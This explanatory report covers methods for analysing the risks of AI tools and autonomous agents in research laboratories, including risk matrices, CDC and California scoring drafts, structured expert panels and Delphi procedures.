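# Analysing the risks of AI tools in a research laboratory with expert panels, risk matrices and statistical estimates

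## AI tools in the laboratory and the basic terms of risk analysis

Risk analysis is the part of risk management in which people estimate how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be. In a research laboratory that uses AI, the event might be a wrong reagent quantity in a protocol drafted by a chatbot, or a false conclusion based on a model's incorrect analysis of data. "AI tool" here means any AI system used in laboratory work, from a chatbot that drafts text to an agent that operates instruments. An agent is software that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a given goal.

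A laboratory can analyse these risks by scoring them in a table of categories, by asking a panel of experts for probabilities, or by estimating the probabilities from tests and records. Risk analysts disagree about how far to trust each method. Because AI tools are new to research laboratories, much of the evidence comes from clinical and public-health laboratories and from other fields.

### What the tools do

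It helps to sort the tools by autonomy, which is roughly how much happens after a tool produces an output and before a person looks at it.

At the low end, the tool only writes text, such as a summary of papers or a draft protocol, and a person reads it before anything happens at the bench. This use is already common. OpenAI says about 200,000 people a week rely on ChatGPT for advanced life-science work. AI tools now also draft the laboratory's own records. In Michigan Public's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026), Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, recalls the first time she saw a notebook entry that a model had written. An error in a notebook misinforms the colleagues who later rely on it, even though the experiment itself is unaffected.

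In calculation and data interpretation, the output is a number or a verdict: the volume of stock solution for a dilution, say, or the label on a cell image. A careful person can redo one dilution in a minute. Nobody can redo the image analysis at Recursion, a drug-discovery company whose robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

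Tools that plan research go further, because they propose what to do next. *Artificial intelligence agents get ready to take on the scientific method* (Moran, 2026) reports on two papers that *Nature* published on May 19, 2026, each about a system that generates hypotheses, designs experiments, analyses the data and then refines the hypotheses. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo on cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. The reactions have many components, so the number of possible recipes is enormous. The model proposed recipes, Ginkgo's robots ran them, and the results went back to the model. After two months and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the cost of the protein was about 40% below a published benchmark from a Stanford laboratory, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed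 experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. A person could hardly check that many recipes one by one, but can still check the rules of the search.

The most advanced tools are agents that run the instruments themselves. The most developed example in late 2026 is AutoDNA, a molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. "An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular operations" (Wu et al., *Nature*, November 4) describes the system. A user types a request in ordinary language. Separate agents then search the literature, select reagents, design the protocol, write the code, execute it on the hardware and analyse the results, and the analysis feeds into the next round (江, 2026, *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*). Each instrument has a plain-language description of its capabilities and a uniform code interface, so a model can combine instruments that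 nobody connected in advance. A scheduling layer checks the programs and tracks each instrument's state.

The system links more than 20 types of instrument, and its builders tested it on four applications, according to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026). It optimised enzymatic DNA synthesis to yields comparable with those of experts. It ran several protocols at once, 3.2 times faster. It detected a cancer mutation that clinical testing had also found. In the longest run, which took 11,382 hardware operations, it wrote digital information into DNA and read it back exactly.

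Accounts differ on how much human help this took. EconoTimes describes the human role as equipment maintenance, such as restocking reagents and labware. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, gives a longer list. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents and fixed a few equipment failures, and the paper's methods section describes human interpretation of some results. The demonstrations also involved only nucleic acids, not cells or animals. Turner's list is more useful to a risk analyst because each item on it is a point where a person might notice that something has gone wrong. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, whom Turner quotes, worries that there are too few such points: "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Haibo Chen, a co-author of the paper, answers that such a laboratory would need a dedicated safety plan, with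 explicit human authorisation and a way to pause experiments in progress.

### What can go wrong

The harms fall into four kinds.

Injury or damage is the most familiar kind of harm. An AI-drafted clean-up procedure might include a step that pours bleach into acidic waste, which releases chlorine gas. With an agent, a mistake can reach the equipment without a person carrying out the step. AutoDNA runs the code it generates in a simulation before executing it. Turner suggests that this check might catch an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. Researchers also use benchmarks to test AI models on laboratory safety questions, though a good score does not guarantee safe behaviour in a laboratory.

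Invalid results can go unnoticed because they hurt nobody directly and set off no alarm. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination and sample mix-ups among the persistent problems of biological experiments. The best-known case comes from materials science. The A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots and an AI agent make and test new materials around the clock, reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had synthesised dozens of new compounds within days. According to Scientific American, the paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The A-Lab alerts a graduate student when a robot jams, even in the middle of the night, but a wrong interpretation triggers no alert.

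A laboratory can lose confidential data even when an AI tool works correctly. For example, if a doctoral student pastes an unpublished gene sequence or a table of patients' details into a chatbot hosted by an outside company, the laboratory no longer controls who can see the material.

Misuse means that someone uses the tool to cause harm on purpose. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The same concern applies to a laboratory that carries out physical experiments from plain-language requests. The simulation in AutoDNA does not prevent this kind of misuse, because a dangerous experiment can consist entirely of correct instrument commands. James Zou made this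 point in a commentary on the AutoDNA paper, and Turner concludes from it that laboratories should screen proposed experiments before running them. He adds, fairly, that the paper does not show that novices could do dangerous work with the system.

### Hazard, likelihood, severity and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a wrong reagent quantity in an AI-written protocol. This error causes harm only if someone follows the protocol, nobody notices the mistake in time, and the wrong quantity matters for that reaction.

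Likelihood is how probable or how frequent a harmful event is. It means little without a unit, such as per operation or per run. Suppose that one hardware operation in 10,000 fails, and that failures are independent. Over a run of 11,382 operations, the length of AutoDNA's storage experiment, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^11,382, or about 68%.

Severity is how bad the consequences are if the event happens. Some sources call it impact or consequence.

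Risk combines likelihood and severity, and a full description of it lists the possible harms with their probabilities. In an invented example, an AI tool drafts 500 protocols a year, and 2% of them, or ten a year, contain a wrong quantity. A colleague reads every draft and catches nine of the ten, so on average one faulty protocol a year reaches the bench and spoils a batch worth €400. The risk that remains after controls such as this check is called residual risk. In a rarer failure, one draft in 10,000 slips past the colleague and ruins a detector worth €8,000. That happens once in 20 years on average, so its expected cost is also €400 a year. A small group with no reserve in its budget will not regard the two risks as equal. Multiplying likelihood by severity is a convenient way to summarise a risk, but it hides this difference, which the full list of harms and probabilities preserves.

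Standards define risk in slightly different ways. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general guideline of the International Organization for Standardization, also known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and this effect can be positive. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European edition of the AI guidance ISO/IEC 23894, warns that other standards, such as those concerned with safety, count only negative outcomes, and that this mismatch often causes confusion. The analysis of laboratory harms needs only the negative sense. ISO also notes in its definition of a control that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. That a colleague will catch nine errors in ten is also an assumption, and it may well fail after 200 correct drafts in a row.

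### Scales, chance and ignorance

Analysts can express likelihood and severity in words (qualitative analysis), in scores attached to categories (semi-quantitative), or in measured or estimated units (quantitative). The scale behind the figures determines which arithmetic makes sense.

A ratio scale has a true zero and equal units. Euros, hours of lost work and incidents per year are measured on ratio scales, so four incidents are twice as many as two. An ordinal scale ranks values without showing how far apart they are. If severity 3 stands for losses between €1,000 and €10,000 and severity 4 for losses between €10,000 and €100,000, a 4 is worse than a 3, but the scores do not show by what factor.

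Multiplying ordinal scores can produce a ranking that depends on the numbers used to label the categories. Suppose hazard A has likelihood 1 and severity 5, and hazard B has likelihood 2 and severity 3. Their products are 5 and 6, so B ranks higher. If the labels 1 to 5 are replaced with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keep the categories in the same order, A scores 16 and B scores 8. A now ranks higher, although the hazards have not changed. A laboratory can avoid the multiplication by assigning a risk level directly to each combination of likelihood and severity, but someone then has to justify each level.

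Quantitative analysis has its own difficulty, because "uncertain" covers two different situations. One is chance variation. If the drafting tool's error rate is exactly 2%, then 500 drafts a year will contain ten faulty ones on average, but the number in a given year will usually fall between 4 and 16, and further study cannot predict it exactly. The other is lack of knowledge. The laboratory may not know whether the rate is 2% or 6%, and more testing can reduce this kind of uncertainty. The vocabulary standard ISO 31073, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2022) publishes in an Indian edition, defines uncertainty as a state of "deficiency of information". This definition fits lack of knowledge very well, but it covers chance variation only if not knowing the next outcome counts as missing information.

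The distinction affects what a laboratory should do next. A laboratory that does not know the tool's error rate should probably test the tool before discussing controls, while one that knows the rate but finds the bad years unacceptable has to change the process. With AI tools, the lack of knowledge tends to return. ISO/IEC points out that historical information on AI can be limited and that expectations can change quickly. Last year's error rate may also no longer apply after a supplier updates the model.

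### Where analysis sits in risk management

ISO 31000 arranges risk management as a sequence of steps, and ISO/IEC 23894 follows the same clause structure and adds points specific to AI. The organisation first sets the scope and the criteria, so that it decides how much risk it will accept before it knows the results. For AI, ISO/IEC 23894 recommends a documented inventory of where the organisation develops or uses such systems. In a university laboratory, this inventory may reveal unexpected uses, since anyone with a browser can start using a chatbot.

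The next step, identification, produces a list of what could go wrong. Analysis assigns each entry a likelihood and a severity. Evaluation compares the result with the criteria, and treatment changes what is unacceptable, for example by adding a second reader or by taking a task away from the tool. Monitoring checks whether the controls work and whether the situation has changed. Record-keeping and consultation with the people affected continue throughout.

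The ISO/IEC guidance on AI suggests that users can record how they use an AI system over its whole lifetime. A laboratory would need such a record to estimate the system's failure rate. When an AI system replaces an existing system, the guidance also proposes comparing the risks of the two. People also miscalculate dilutions, so it is often fair to judge a drafting tool by whether it increases the existing risk.

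Neither standard prescribes a single method of analysis. ISO lets people determine likelihood "objectively or subjectively, qualitatively or quantitatively". A companion standard on techniques, IEC 31010 (*Risk management*), covers matrices of consequence and likelihood as well as Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for each uncertain input to obtain the distribution of the result. It also covers surveys, group techniques for collecting judgements, and failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways a process can fail and scores each one. A third edition of ISO's general guideline, *Risk management*, is at the committee draft stage and will replace the 2018 text.

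That leaves the choice of method to the laboratory, and there are four positions on it. Advocates of the risk matrix, a table whose rows and columns are categories of likelihood and severity, think a quick ranking that all staff can understand is more useful than precise figures that are unavailable. Others would put the questions to a panel of experts under a fixed procedure, because they consider informed judgement the best evidence available while records are thin. A third group would test the tool, count its failures and calculate the risks from the counts. A fourth would combine the methods, using a matrix to sort the long list of risks, then judgement and data to assess the few that could change a decision. The groups disagree about whether matrices rank larger risks above smaller ones, whether experts' probabilities match how often the events occur, and whether a failure rate from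 a test still holds once staff use the tool in their own work.

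## The case for scoring risks in a matrix

A laboratory usually has to choose controls for a new AI tool before it has any record of the tool's failures. For example, a postdoc may want to use a chatbot for dilution calculations next week, when nobody knows how often it gets them wrong. Advocates of the risk matrix point out that staff who know the work can still assign this use a severity category and a likelihood category without running any tests. The matrix then gives them a risk level and, if the laboratory has set it up well, a list of things to do before the postdoc begins.

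Jonathan Klane, who has directed safety for hundreds of research laboratories, argues that a risk matrix is easy to build, easy to share and good for comparing risks, and that any assessment is better than none, as Bauder reports in *Beyond the Risk Matrix*. The case for a matrix is stronger when each score leads to a required control. The matrix then works more as a rule, agreed in advance, for deciding which uses of AI deserve the most scrutiny than as a measurement.

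### Building and using a matrix

The University of Illinois publishes a risk matrix for its research laboratories that isn't specific to AI but can be applied to an AI tool. Suppose that a tool writes the heating program for a chemical reactor. The group first writes down specifically what could go wrong. An entry such as "the program overshoots the target temperature and the vessel bursts" has a probability and a consequence that the group can score, while "the AI makes a mistake" is too vague. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also puts this step first, and its *Biological Risk Assessment Process* lists the procedure, the facility, the existing controls and the competence of the staff among the things to consider.

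The group also needs categories. Illinois has five for probability, scored 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which range from "extremely unlikely" to failures that are frequent or inevitable. It has six for severity: 1 for no effect on safety, 4 for minor effects that call for maintenance, 9 for light injuries, 16 for injuries that need medical attention, 25 for critical outcomes, and 49 for a death or the destruction of equipment.

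If the group expects an occasional overshoot (5) and thinks a burst vessel would send someone to a doctor (16), the risk scores 5 × 16 = 80. Illinois requires staff to re-evaluate any process that scores above 63, so the group has to change something. If it fits a temperature cut-off that works independently of the AI tool and judges that bursts are now remote (3), the score falls to 3 × 16 = 48. If it also runs smaller batches, a burst might cause only light injuries (9), and the score falls to 3 × 9 = 27. Klane advises managers to ask which factor a control changes. For example, having a colleague read the heating program makes an overshoot less likely, but a burst would be just as bad.

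Choosing the category scores involves a judgement about what matters. All the Illinois severity scores are squares, which gives grave harm extra weight. An extremely unlikely death scores 1 × 49 = 49, while a frequent failure that only needs maintenance scores 9 × 4 = 36. Plain ranks would reverse that order. But 49 is still below the threshold of 63, so Illinois also requires further review of any failure that could have a critical or catastrophic outcome, whatever its score.

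### A draft for AI in California's testing laboratories

The most detailed matrix for AI in laboratories comes from environmental testing, where laboratories analyse samples such as water and report the results to clients and regulators. California's Environmental Laboratory Technical Advisory Committee (ELTAC) supports the state's accreditation program and the agencies that use accredited laboratories' data, according to the California State Water Board's *Environmental Technical Advisory Committee (ELTAC)*. ELTAC (2026) lists three tasks for its AI subcommittee: define AI for laboratory purposes, set out when laboratories should and should not use it, and draft a recommendation to the accreditation program.

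A working file from the California State Water Board contains members' proposals. One, which the subcommittee discussed on 29 July 2026, is a five-by-five matrix in the style of drug-manufacturing rules. The user scores the tool's intended use, not the product, on two scales.

| Score | Severity if the output is wrong | Reliance on the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible: no effect on data, quality or decisions | Isolated: occasional advice that nobody keeps or uses for decisions |
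| 2 | Minor: easy to correct, no direct effect on regulated work | Limited: infrequent help, with knowledgeable staff verifying all of it |
| 3 | Moderate: rework, delay or a wrong preliminary conclusion | Routine: regular help in a controlled workflow, with mandatory review |
| 4 | Major: could affect a test, a report or a regulated record | Decision support: real influence on decisions, but staff give final approval |
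| 5 | Critical: could release invalid data or cause harm | Automated: output triggers actions with little or no independent review |

The user multiplies the two scores, and the product determines the minimum controls.

| Product | Tier | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1, basic | Guidance on approved use, a confidentiality check, an accountable user |
| 3–5 | 2, limited | Written statement of intended use, tests on representative output, human review |
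| 6–9 | 3, controlled | Formal risk assessment, challenge testing, a record of the model version, training |
| 10–16 | 4, qualified | Approval by quality assurance, supplier assessment, independent verification, audit trail |
| 17–25 | 5, validated or restricted | Validation over the tool's whole life and ongoing monitoring, or a ban if adequate control is not feasible |

Drafting a standard operating procedure (SOP) for an expert to review has severity 3 and reliance 2, so it scores 3 × 2 = 6 and falls in Tier 3. Calculating the concentrations that a laboratory will report scores 4 × 4 = 16, the top of Tier 4. A tool that automatically approves and reports final results scores 5 × 5 = 25 and falls in Tier 5.

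A second set of rules limits how far a low score can relax the controls. A use goes into at least Tier 4 if the AI handles raw analytical data, performs reportable calculations, connects to instruments or uses confidential client information, among other triggers. It goes into Tier 5, or the laboratory prohibits it, if the AI can release results, alter raw data or override a failed quality check on its own. For example, if a laboratory verified every reportable concentration and scored its reliance as 2, the product would be 8, but the use would stay in Tier 4.

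Under the draft, human review also lowers a score only if it is independent, technically competent and capable of detecting the failure in question. This would rule out a reviewer who has come to expect correct drafts from the tool. The rule is one of the most useful in the document, and a research laboratory could adopt it unchanged. The severity scale would need adapting, because it depends on regulated records and reports to clients. A research group might define a major error as one that could change a figure in a published paper.

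One minor flaw is that the coloured grid labels a product of 5 "moderate", like 6 to 9, while the tier table puts it in the same tier as 3 and 4.

### Reliance in place of likelihood

Most matrices have likelihood on one axis, but the California draft uses reliance, which is how directly and how often people act on the output. Reliance does not include how often the output is wrong. A model that miscalculates one concentration in ten and one that miscalculates one in ten thousand both score 16 if the laboratory uses them in the same way. The product is therefore closer to a measure of how exposed the laboratory would be to an error, and is not a risk in the usual sense.

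For a new AI tool, scoring reliance is probably better than scoring the error rate. Staff know how they use a tool but would have to guess its error rate. A supplier's update can change the error rate overnight without changing the reliance score. The laboratory can also reduce reliance itself, by adding a check. Klane similarly argues for scoring exposure separately from probability, because managers can control exposure most directly. The drawback is that a much more accurate model doesn't get a lower score. The laboratory accounts for accuracy later, when it carries out the tests that the tier requires.

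The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a similar choice in its 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug development. Covington's *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025) explains that FDA bases "model risk" on the significance of the decision and on model influence, which is the weight of the model's output relative to other sources of information. In an example from the guidance, a model alone decides which drug trial participants go home and which stay for monitoring. BioSpace's *FDA's New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* reports that FDA rates both factors high because a high-risk patient sent home could have a life-threatening reaction without proper treatment.

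Reliance also makes the multiplication easier to defend. A use with critical severity and isolated reliance scores 5 × 1 = 5 and lands in Tier 2, below a use with moderate severity and routine reliance, which scores 9. If the second axis were likelihood, the laboratory would apply light controls to a rare catastrophe, the problem Illinois needs its extra rule to fix. With reliance, the result is reasonable because an output that nobody keeps or uses for decisions can do little damage. The subcommittee has not kept reliance and likelihood separate, and its meeting notes give the axes as severity and reliance in one place and as likelihood and impact in another.

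### The rival drafts and the July meeting

Another proposal in the California file has three tiers and no scores. It sorts uses by how close they come to the path from the sample to the final report. It prohibits AI for any calculation, transformation or interpretation of raw instrument data. The stated reason is that errors in this work are hard to detect afterwards and directly threaten the integrity of the data. The matrix would permit the same calculations with Tier 4 controls.

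The proposals differ most visibly on chromatography, a technique that separates a mixture and shows each component as a peak. Analysts integrate each peak, or measure the area under it, to find how much of a substance is present. In the matrix, an AI tool that identifies peaks and proposes integrations scores 5 × 4 = 20, so the laboratory has to validate it fully or restrict it. The three-tier draft bans it. A third member's worksheet adds five scores instead of multiplying two, and it gives manual integration 11 points, just enough for the top tier. Outside the committee, *Practical AI in Environmental and Cannabis Testing Labs*, a 2026 conference talk, takes the same position as the ban and keeps raw measurements, calculations and sign-off under full human control.

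A ban is simple to enforce, and nobody can get around it by arguing a score down by a point. But it excludes a tool no matter how well it performs in validation. Much of what people in a research laboratory want AI for is calculation and data analysis, so a ban would remove most of the benefit along with the risk.

A matrix also has a cell for every combination of ratings, while shorter schemes can leave gaps. One proposal in the file assigns the risk tier by asking whether the use has access to client data and whether it directly affects data quality. Two noes make a use low-risk, client data alone makes it medium, and two yeses make it high. The proposal has no category for a use that affects data quality without touching client data, although much of the work in a research laboratory is of this kind.

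At the July meeting, the group agreed that the matrix approach was sound and gave useful detail that three flat tiers lacked (ELTAC, *AI risk assessment framework meeting*, 2026). Because the draft came from drug manufacturing, the group decided to adapt it rather than adopt it unchanged. It would name the five tiers No Impact, Low, Medium, High and Prohibited, so that nobody confuses them with the scores. Members chose to keep multiplying the two ratings because this amplifies high-risk combinations. A use rated 5 on both scales scores 25 and a use rated 3 on both scores 9, whereas addition would give 10 and 6.

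They also planned a worksheet that staff would fill in for every new use, which would take about five minutes with practice. At that rate, a laboratory with 40 uses of AI could score all of them in under three and a half hours. The questions would fall under four headings: auditability, data security, reproducibility, and record retention together with ethical use. The notes do not include a way to relate a total over these headings to the product of two scores.

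One of the group's ideas was to put activities that a laboratory cannot retain, reproduce or control straight into the prohibited tier. According to the same notes, keeping a copy of a cloud-hosted model such as ChatGPT is largely impractical. If read strictly, the rule would therefore prohibit most of the chatbots that staff already use, including for work that the original draft puts in Tier 1. The group also discussed a milder remedy, which is to document the model version where possible.

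In mid-August 2026 all this was still a proposal. The subcommittee had cancelled its meeting of 19 August and listed further meetings into January 2027. ELTAC leaves any final action to a vote of the full committee.

### The CDC's spreadsheet for biological risks

A single likelihood score can hide a lot of guessing. One remedy is to split the score into parts that staff can look up. CDC's *Semi-Quantitative Risk Characterization Tool for Biological Risk Assessments* (August 2026) is a user guide to an Excel workbook that does this for clinical and public-health laboratories. The workbook covers infectious agents, not AI.

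The assessor scores six factors for likelihood: how stable and transmissible the agent is, staff training, engineering controls such as biosafety cabinets, administrative controls, procedural controls, and protective equipment. Raw scores run from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The agent's properties and staff training each count for 20%, and the other four factors for 15% each. Consequence has two factors, the severity of the disease (80%) and the availability of vaccines and treatments (20%).

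The guide's main example is a specimen mix-up during unpackaging, in a laboratory that tests for H5N1 avian influenza. The virus scores 4 for its exposure characteristics. Most staff are highly trained, which gives a 2, and procedural controls also get a 2. The other three factors score 1. The likelihood score is

0.20 × 4 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + 2 + 1) = 1.95.

The disease scores 4 for severity and 3 for countermeasures, so the consequence score is

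0.80 × 4 + 0.20 × 3 = 3.8.

The workbook plots the two results as a point on a grid instead of multiplying them. The grid runs from 1 to 4 in each direction and shades from green to red. A manager can then see that the mix-up has a fairly low likelihood score and almost the highest possible consequence score, which a single product would hide.

Scoring the factors separately also shows where to act. In the same laboratory, improper use of the biosafety cabinet has a likelihood score of 3.20. The laboratory cannot change the virus's properties, but the guide proposes hands-on training, step-by-step checklists, better maintenance of the cabinet and stricter use of protective equipment, which together would lower the score to 2.05. Training and checklists account for 0.85 of that 1.15-point drop. Similar measures would lower the score for misuse of protective equipment from 3.05 to 1.9, and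 both risks would move from high to moderate. These lower scores are forecasts that assume the training works and people follow the checklists, so CDC tells laboratories to check the effect afterwards against incident reports and audits.

The guide acknowledges that its raw scores are ordinal, that its totals are not probabilities, and that its criteria and weights come from expert discussions and practical use rather than external validation. A disclaimer adds that the document does not represent the CDC's official position. A wrong category or weight can move a risk into a different region of the grid. A general list of factors can also fit a particular event badly, as in the specimen mix-up. The virus's stability and transmissibility contribute 0.8 of the 1.95 points, although they affect only whether a mix-up leads to an infection, not whether someone confuses two tubes.

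Laboratories that change the weights should check whether reasonable alternatives would alter their priorities. In this example, the order stays the same when all six factors have equal weights. The mix-up then scores 1.83 instead of 1.95, misuse of protective equipment 3.00 instead of 3.05, and improper use of the cabinet 3.17 instead of 3.20.

A research laboratory could write a similar list for an AI agent, with factors such as the staff's ability to recognise a wrong output and the quality of the simulation run before the hardware moves. Institutions may change the guide's criteria if they document the changes. The guide also cautions that the tool may be unsuitable when highly uncertain or novel work needs a more detailed expert review, and some uses of AI agents will fit that description.

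### When people score the same risk differently

The most common complaint about matrices in practice is that the scores depend on who gives them. Klane, for all his support, says that if you ask three safety professionals to rate a risk, "you're going to get five different answers." Drug manufacturers have had the same trouble. FDA's *Q9(R1) Quality Risk Management* (2023) announced a revision of the industry's international guidance, and one of the problems that the revision addresses is the high level of subjectivity in risk assessments. (Critics also argue that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order even when everyone agrees on the categories, which is a separate dispute.)

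How much the disagreement matters depends on where the use sits in the grid. The SOP draft from the California file scores 3 × 2 = 6. If a second assessor puts reliance at 3, the product is 9 and the use stays in Tier 3. If they instead put severity at 2, because they think a bad draft is easy to correct, the product is 4 and the use drops to Tier 2, where the laboratory no longer has to do challenge testing. For reportable concentrations, lowering either score by one point gives 12, which is still in Tier 4, and raising either by one point gives 20 and stricter controls.

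Advocates can also reply that disagreement over scores is useful. If one person scores reliance on a drafting tool as 2 and another scores it as 4, they may discover that the first checks every line against the source and the second skims. A group that never scored the tool might not find this out until a batch failed. For the discussion to help, people have to write down their reasons, and they have to score separately before they talk. CDC asks assessors to base each score on documents such as training records and maintenance logs, to choose the higher score when they are unsure, and to keep the evidence with the assessment. The form also has fields for the assessors' names, the supervisor and the date. A later reader can then see who judged an error to be minor and why, and can change that score if the laboratory has since logged three spoiled batches.

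## The case for a structured expert panel

Members of a structured panel follow a fixed procedure for scoring risks separately, comparing their scores and writing down their reasons. They also estimate quantities instead of choosing categories. Rather than rating an error "unlikely", each panellist might estimate how many of the next 1,000 AI-drafted protocols will contain a wrong reagent quantity. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as extracting what experts know about an uncertain quantity and expressing it as a probability distribution. That report is about healthcare decisions, and most of the guidance on panels comes from healthcare, conservation and food safety, so a research laboratory has to adapt it.

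Like a matrix, a panel can assess a new tool that has no record of failures yet, because the people around the tool already know how often colleagues miss a mistake in a long protocol, which reactions tolerate 10% too much enzyme, and how similar models have failed elsewhere. Some questions also can't be tested for a long time, such as how carefully people will read the tool's drafts after six months of good ones.

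The knowledge needed to estimate a risk is spread over several people. Suppose that an agent programs a robot to dispense a thick glycerol solution that stops a reaction. A technician knows that the robot will dispense too little because thick liquids cling to the pipette tip. An engineer knows that the model behind the agent tends to copy settings from protocols for water. The safety officer knows what happens if the reaction doesn't stop, but none of the three could estimate the risk well alone.

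An ordinary meeting of these people can waste what they know. If the professor opens with "one in a thousand", the others anchor on that figure and adjust too little from it. Junior staff may defer to the professor even when they know better. Soares and colleagues also describe availability bias, in which people judge probability by how easily they can recall an example. People who want the tool may be too optimistic, and experts in general tend to give ranges that are too narrow. A fixed procedure can't correct an error that the whole panel shares, but it limits these effects by collecting private estimates before the discussion, hiding who gave which number, and asking for extreme values before best guesses.

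A panel is not always worth convening. Soares and colleagues warn that too little may be known about a new subject for experts to narrow the range. At the other extreme, if staff can run 200 dilution calculations through a chatbot in an afternoon and check the answers, they should measure the error rate that way instead of asking a panel to guess it.

### Who should sit on the panel

For an AI agent that runs instruments, the panel needs someone who does the bench work, someone who maintains the instruments, someone who knows how AI models fail, a safety officer, and someone who checks the results. A person from another laboratory that already uses the tool would also help. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends 10 to 20 participants but notes that groups improve only slightly beyond 6 to 12. Many research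 groups are smaller than that and would have to recruit people from neighbouring groups.

Seniority is a poor basis for choosing panel members. According to Hemming and colleagues, experience, publications and peer recommendations help find candidates but are poor guides to who will give good estimates. Their main criterion is whether the person can understand the questions, and they also look for variety in age, background, education and specialisation. On this view, a technician who has never published a paper belongs on the panel as much as the professor does.

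Olaf Helmer, who helped create the Delphi method, argued in 1949 that people with very narrow expertise may not make the best panellists (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023, *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*). A narrow specialist is probably most useful while the panel is looking for hazards, since one person is enough to spot a hazard, but estimating how often it leads to harm requires understanding the whole process.

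Running the panel usually takes a coordinator, a problem owner who decides what the panel needs to estimate, a facilitator who leads the discussion, and an analyst who processes the numbers. One person can fill several of these roles. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinical trials of treatments for rare diseases, advises recruiting experts who are not involved in the trial. By the same logic, the researcher who pushed for buying an AI tool can be the problem owner but shouldn't give estimates. The supplier's engineers can answer factual questions but shouldn't give estimates either.

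### Finding the hazards

Panellists can rate only the hazards on their list, so they need to build the list first. One way is to ask what could go wrong at each step of the process: the request to the AI tool, the draft, the review, the preparation of reagents, the run and the interpretation of the results. It helps if panellists do this alone at first. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants investigated and submitted candidate issues, then scored the collected issues privately, discussed them and scored them again.

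The coordinator then merges duplicates and turns each hazard into a question with a unit. "The AI gets the buffer wrong" might become "In how many of the next 1,000 drafts will the buffer's pH be off by more than 0.5 after a colleague has read the draft?" Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two people who know the subject, ideally from outside the panel, check the questions for ambiguity.

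Language models can add failures that human teams have not listed. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, tested this on a system that plans radiotherapy automatically from a patient's CT scan. Human teams had already analysed the system using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They scored each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN). For the new study, medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers each worked with a language model of their choice. One gave the model the system's user manual, while others steered it towards particular kinds of error. The models generated 190 failures. The team removed 44 that were vague, implausible or irrelevant and 67 duplicates, which left 79 that the earlier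 analyses had not listed.

The team scored these 79 by consensus, without looking at the models' scores during the discussion. Only three had an RPN above 125, the threshold from an earlier study, and all three were human failures. The highest, at 8 × 5 × 9 = 360, was a user skipping the quality checks because they assume the software has done them. The other two were staff leaving the responsibility to someone else without saying so (256) and nobody being assigned to validate the outlines that the system draws on the scan (192). A research laboratory could easily have the same problems with AI-drafted protocols.

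The models were much less useful for rating the failures. Their average RPN was 110, against 36 from the experts, because they rated the failures as more severe and harder to detect. Their ranking of the failures matched the experts' barely more than chance would, scoring 0.53 on an index where 0.5 means chance agreement and 1 means the same order. The models included ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and current ones may well do better. Even so, panellists should see a model's scores only after they have given their own, since seeing them earlier could pull their ratings towards the model's.

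The study has no comparison in which the same people spent the same time on the task without a model, so some of the 79 failures might have come up anyway. Two groups of users in South Africa did find several of the top-ranked failures plausible, although they thought their own safeguards made these failures less likely. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams reached a similar view of language models in a 2025 study of product risks, which Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues summarise in *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*. Safety experts found the models' guidance inconsistent, generic and sometimes unrealistic, but the models may still help with first ideas.

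### Delphi

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed Delphi in the late 1940s and early 1950s to improve forecasts. A classical Delphi panel often starts with open questions, so the search for hazards can serve as its first round. The panellists then work alone to answer closed questions and explain their answers. The organisers send each panellist their own answers and an anonymous summary of the group's, typically with the median, the spread and the reasons. The panellists can then keep or change their answers, and the organisers repeat the cycle at least once.

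Suppose most panellists expect about 5 wrong quantities in 1,000 reviewed drafts, but one expects 80 and explains that reviewers never open the supplementary table that lists the stock concentrations. The others may raise their estimates because of this argument, without knowing whether it came from the professor or a new doctoral student. Anonymity also lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

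The organisers stop when the answers are stable, when the panel reaches consensus, or after a set number of rounds. Khodyakov and colleagues say that two or three rounds are generally enough. With more rounds, people drop out, and those with unusual views may give in just to finish. The organisers also have to define consensus, and Soares and colleagues report definitions ranging from 51% to 80% agreement. If a laboratory picks the definition after seeing the answers, it can almost always find one that they meet.

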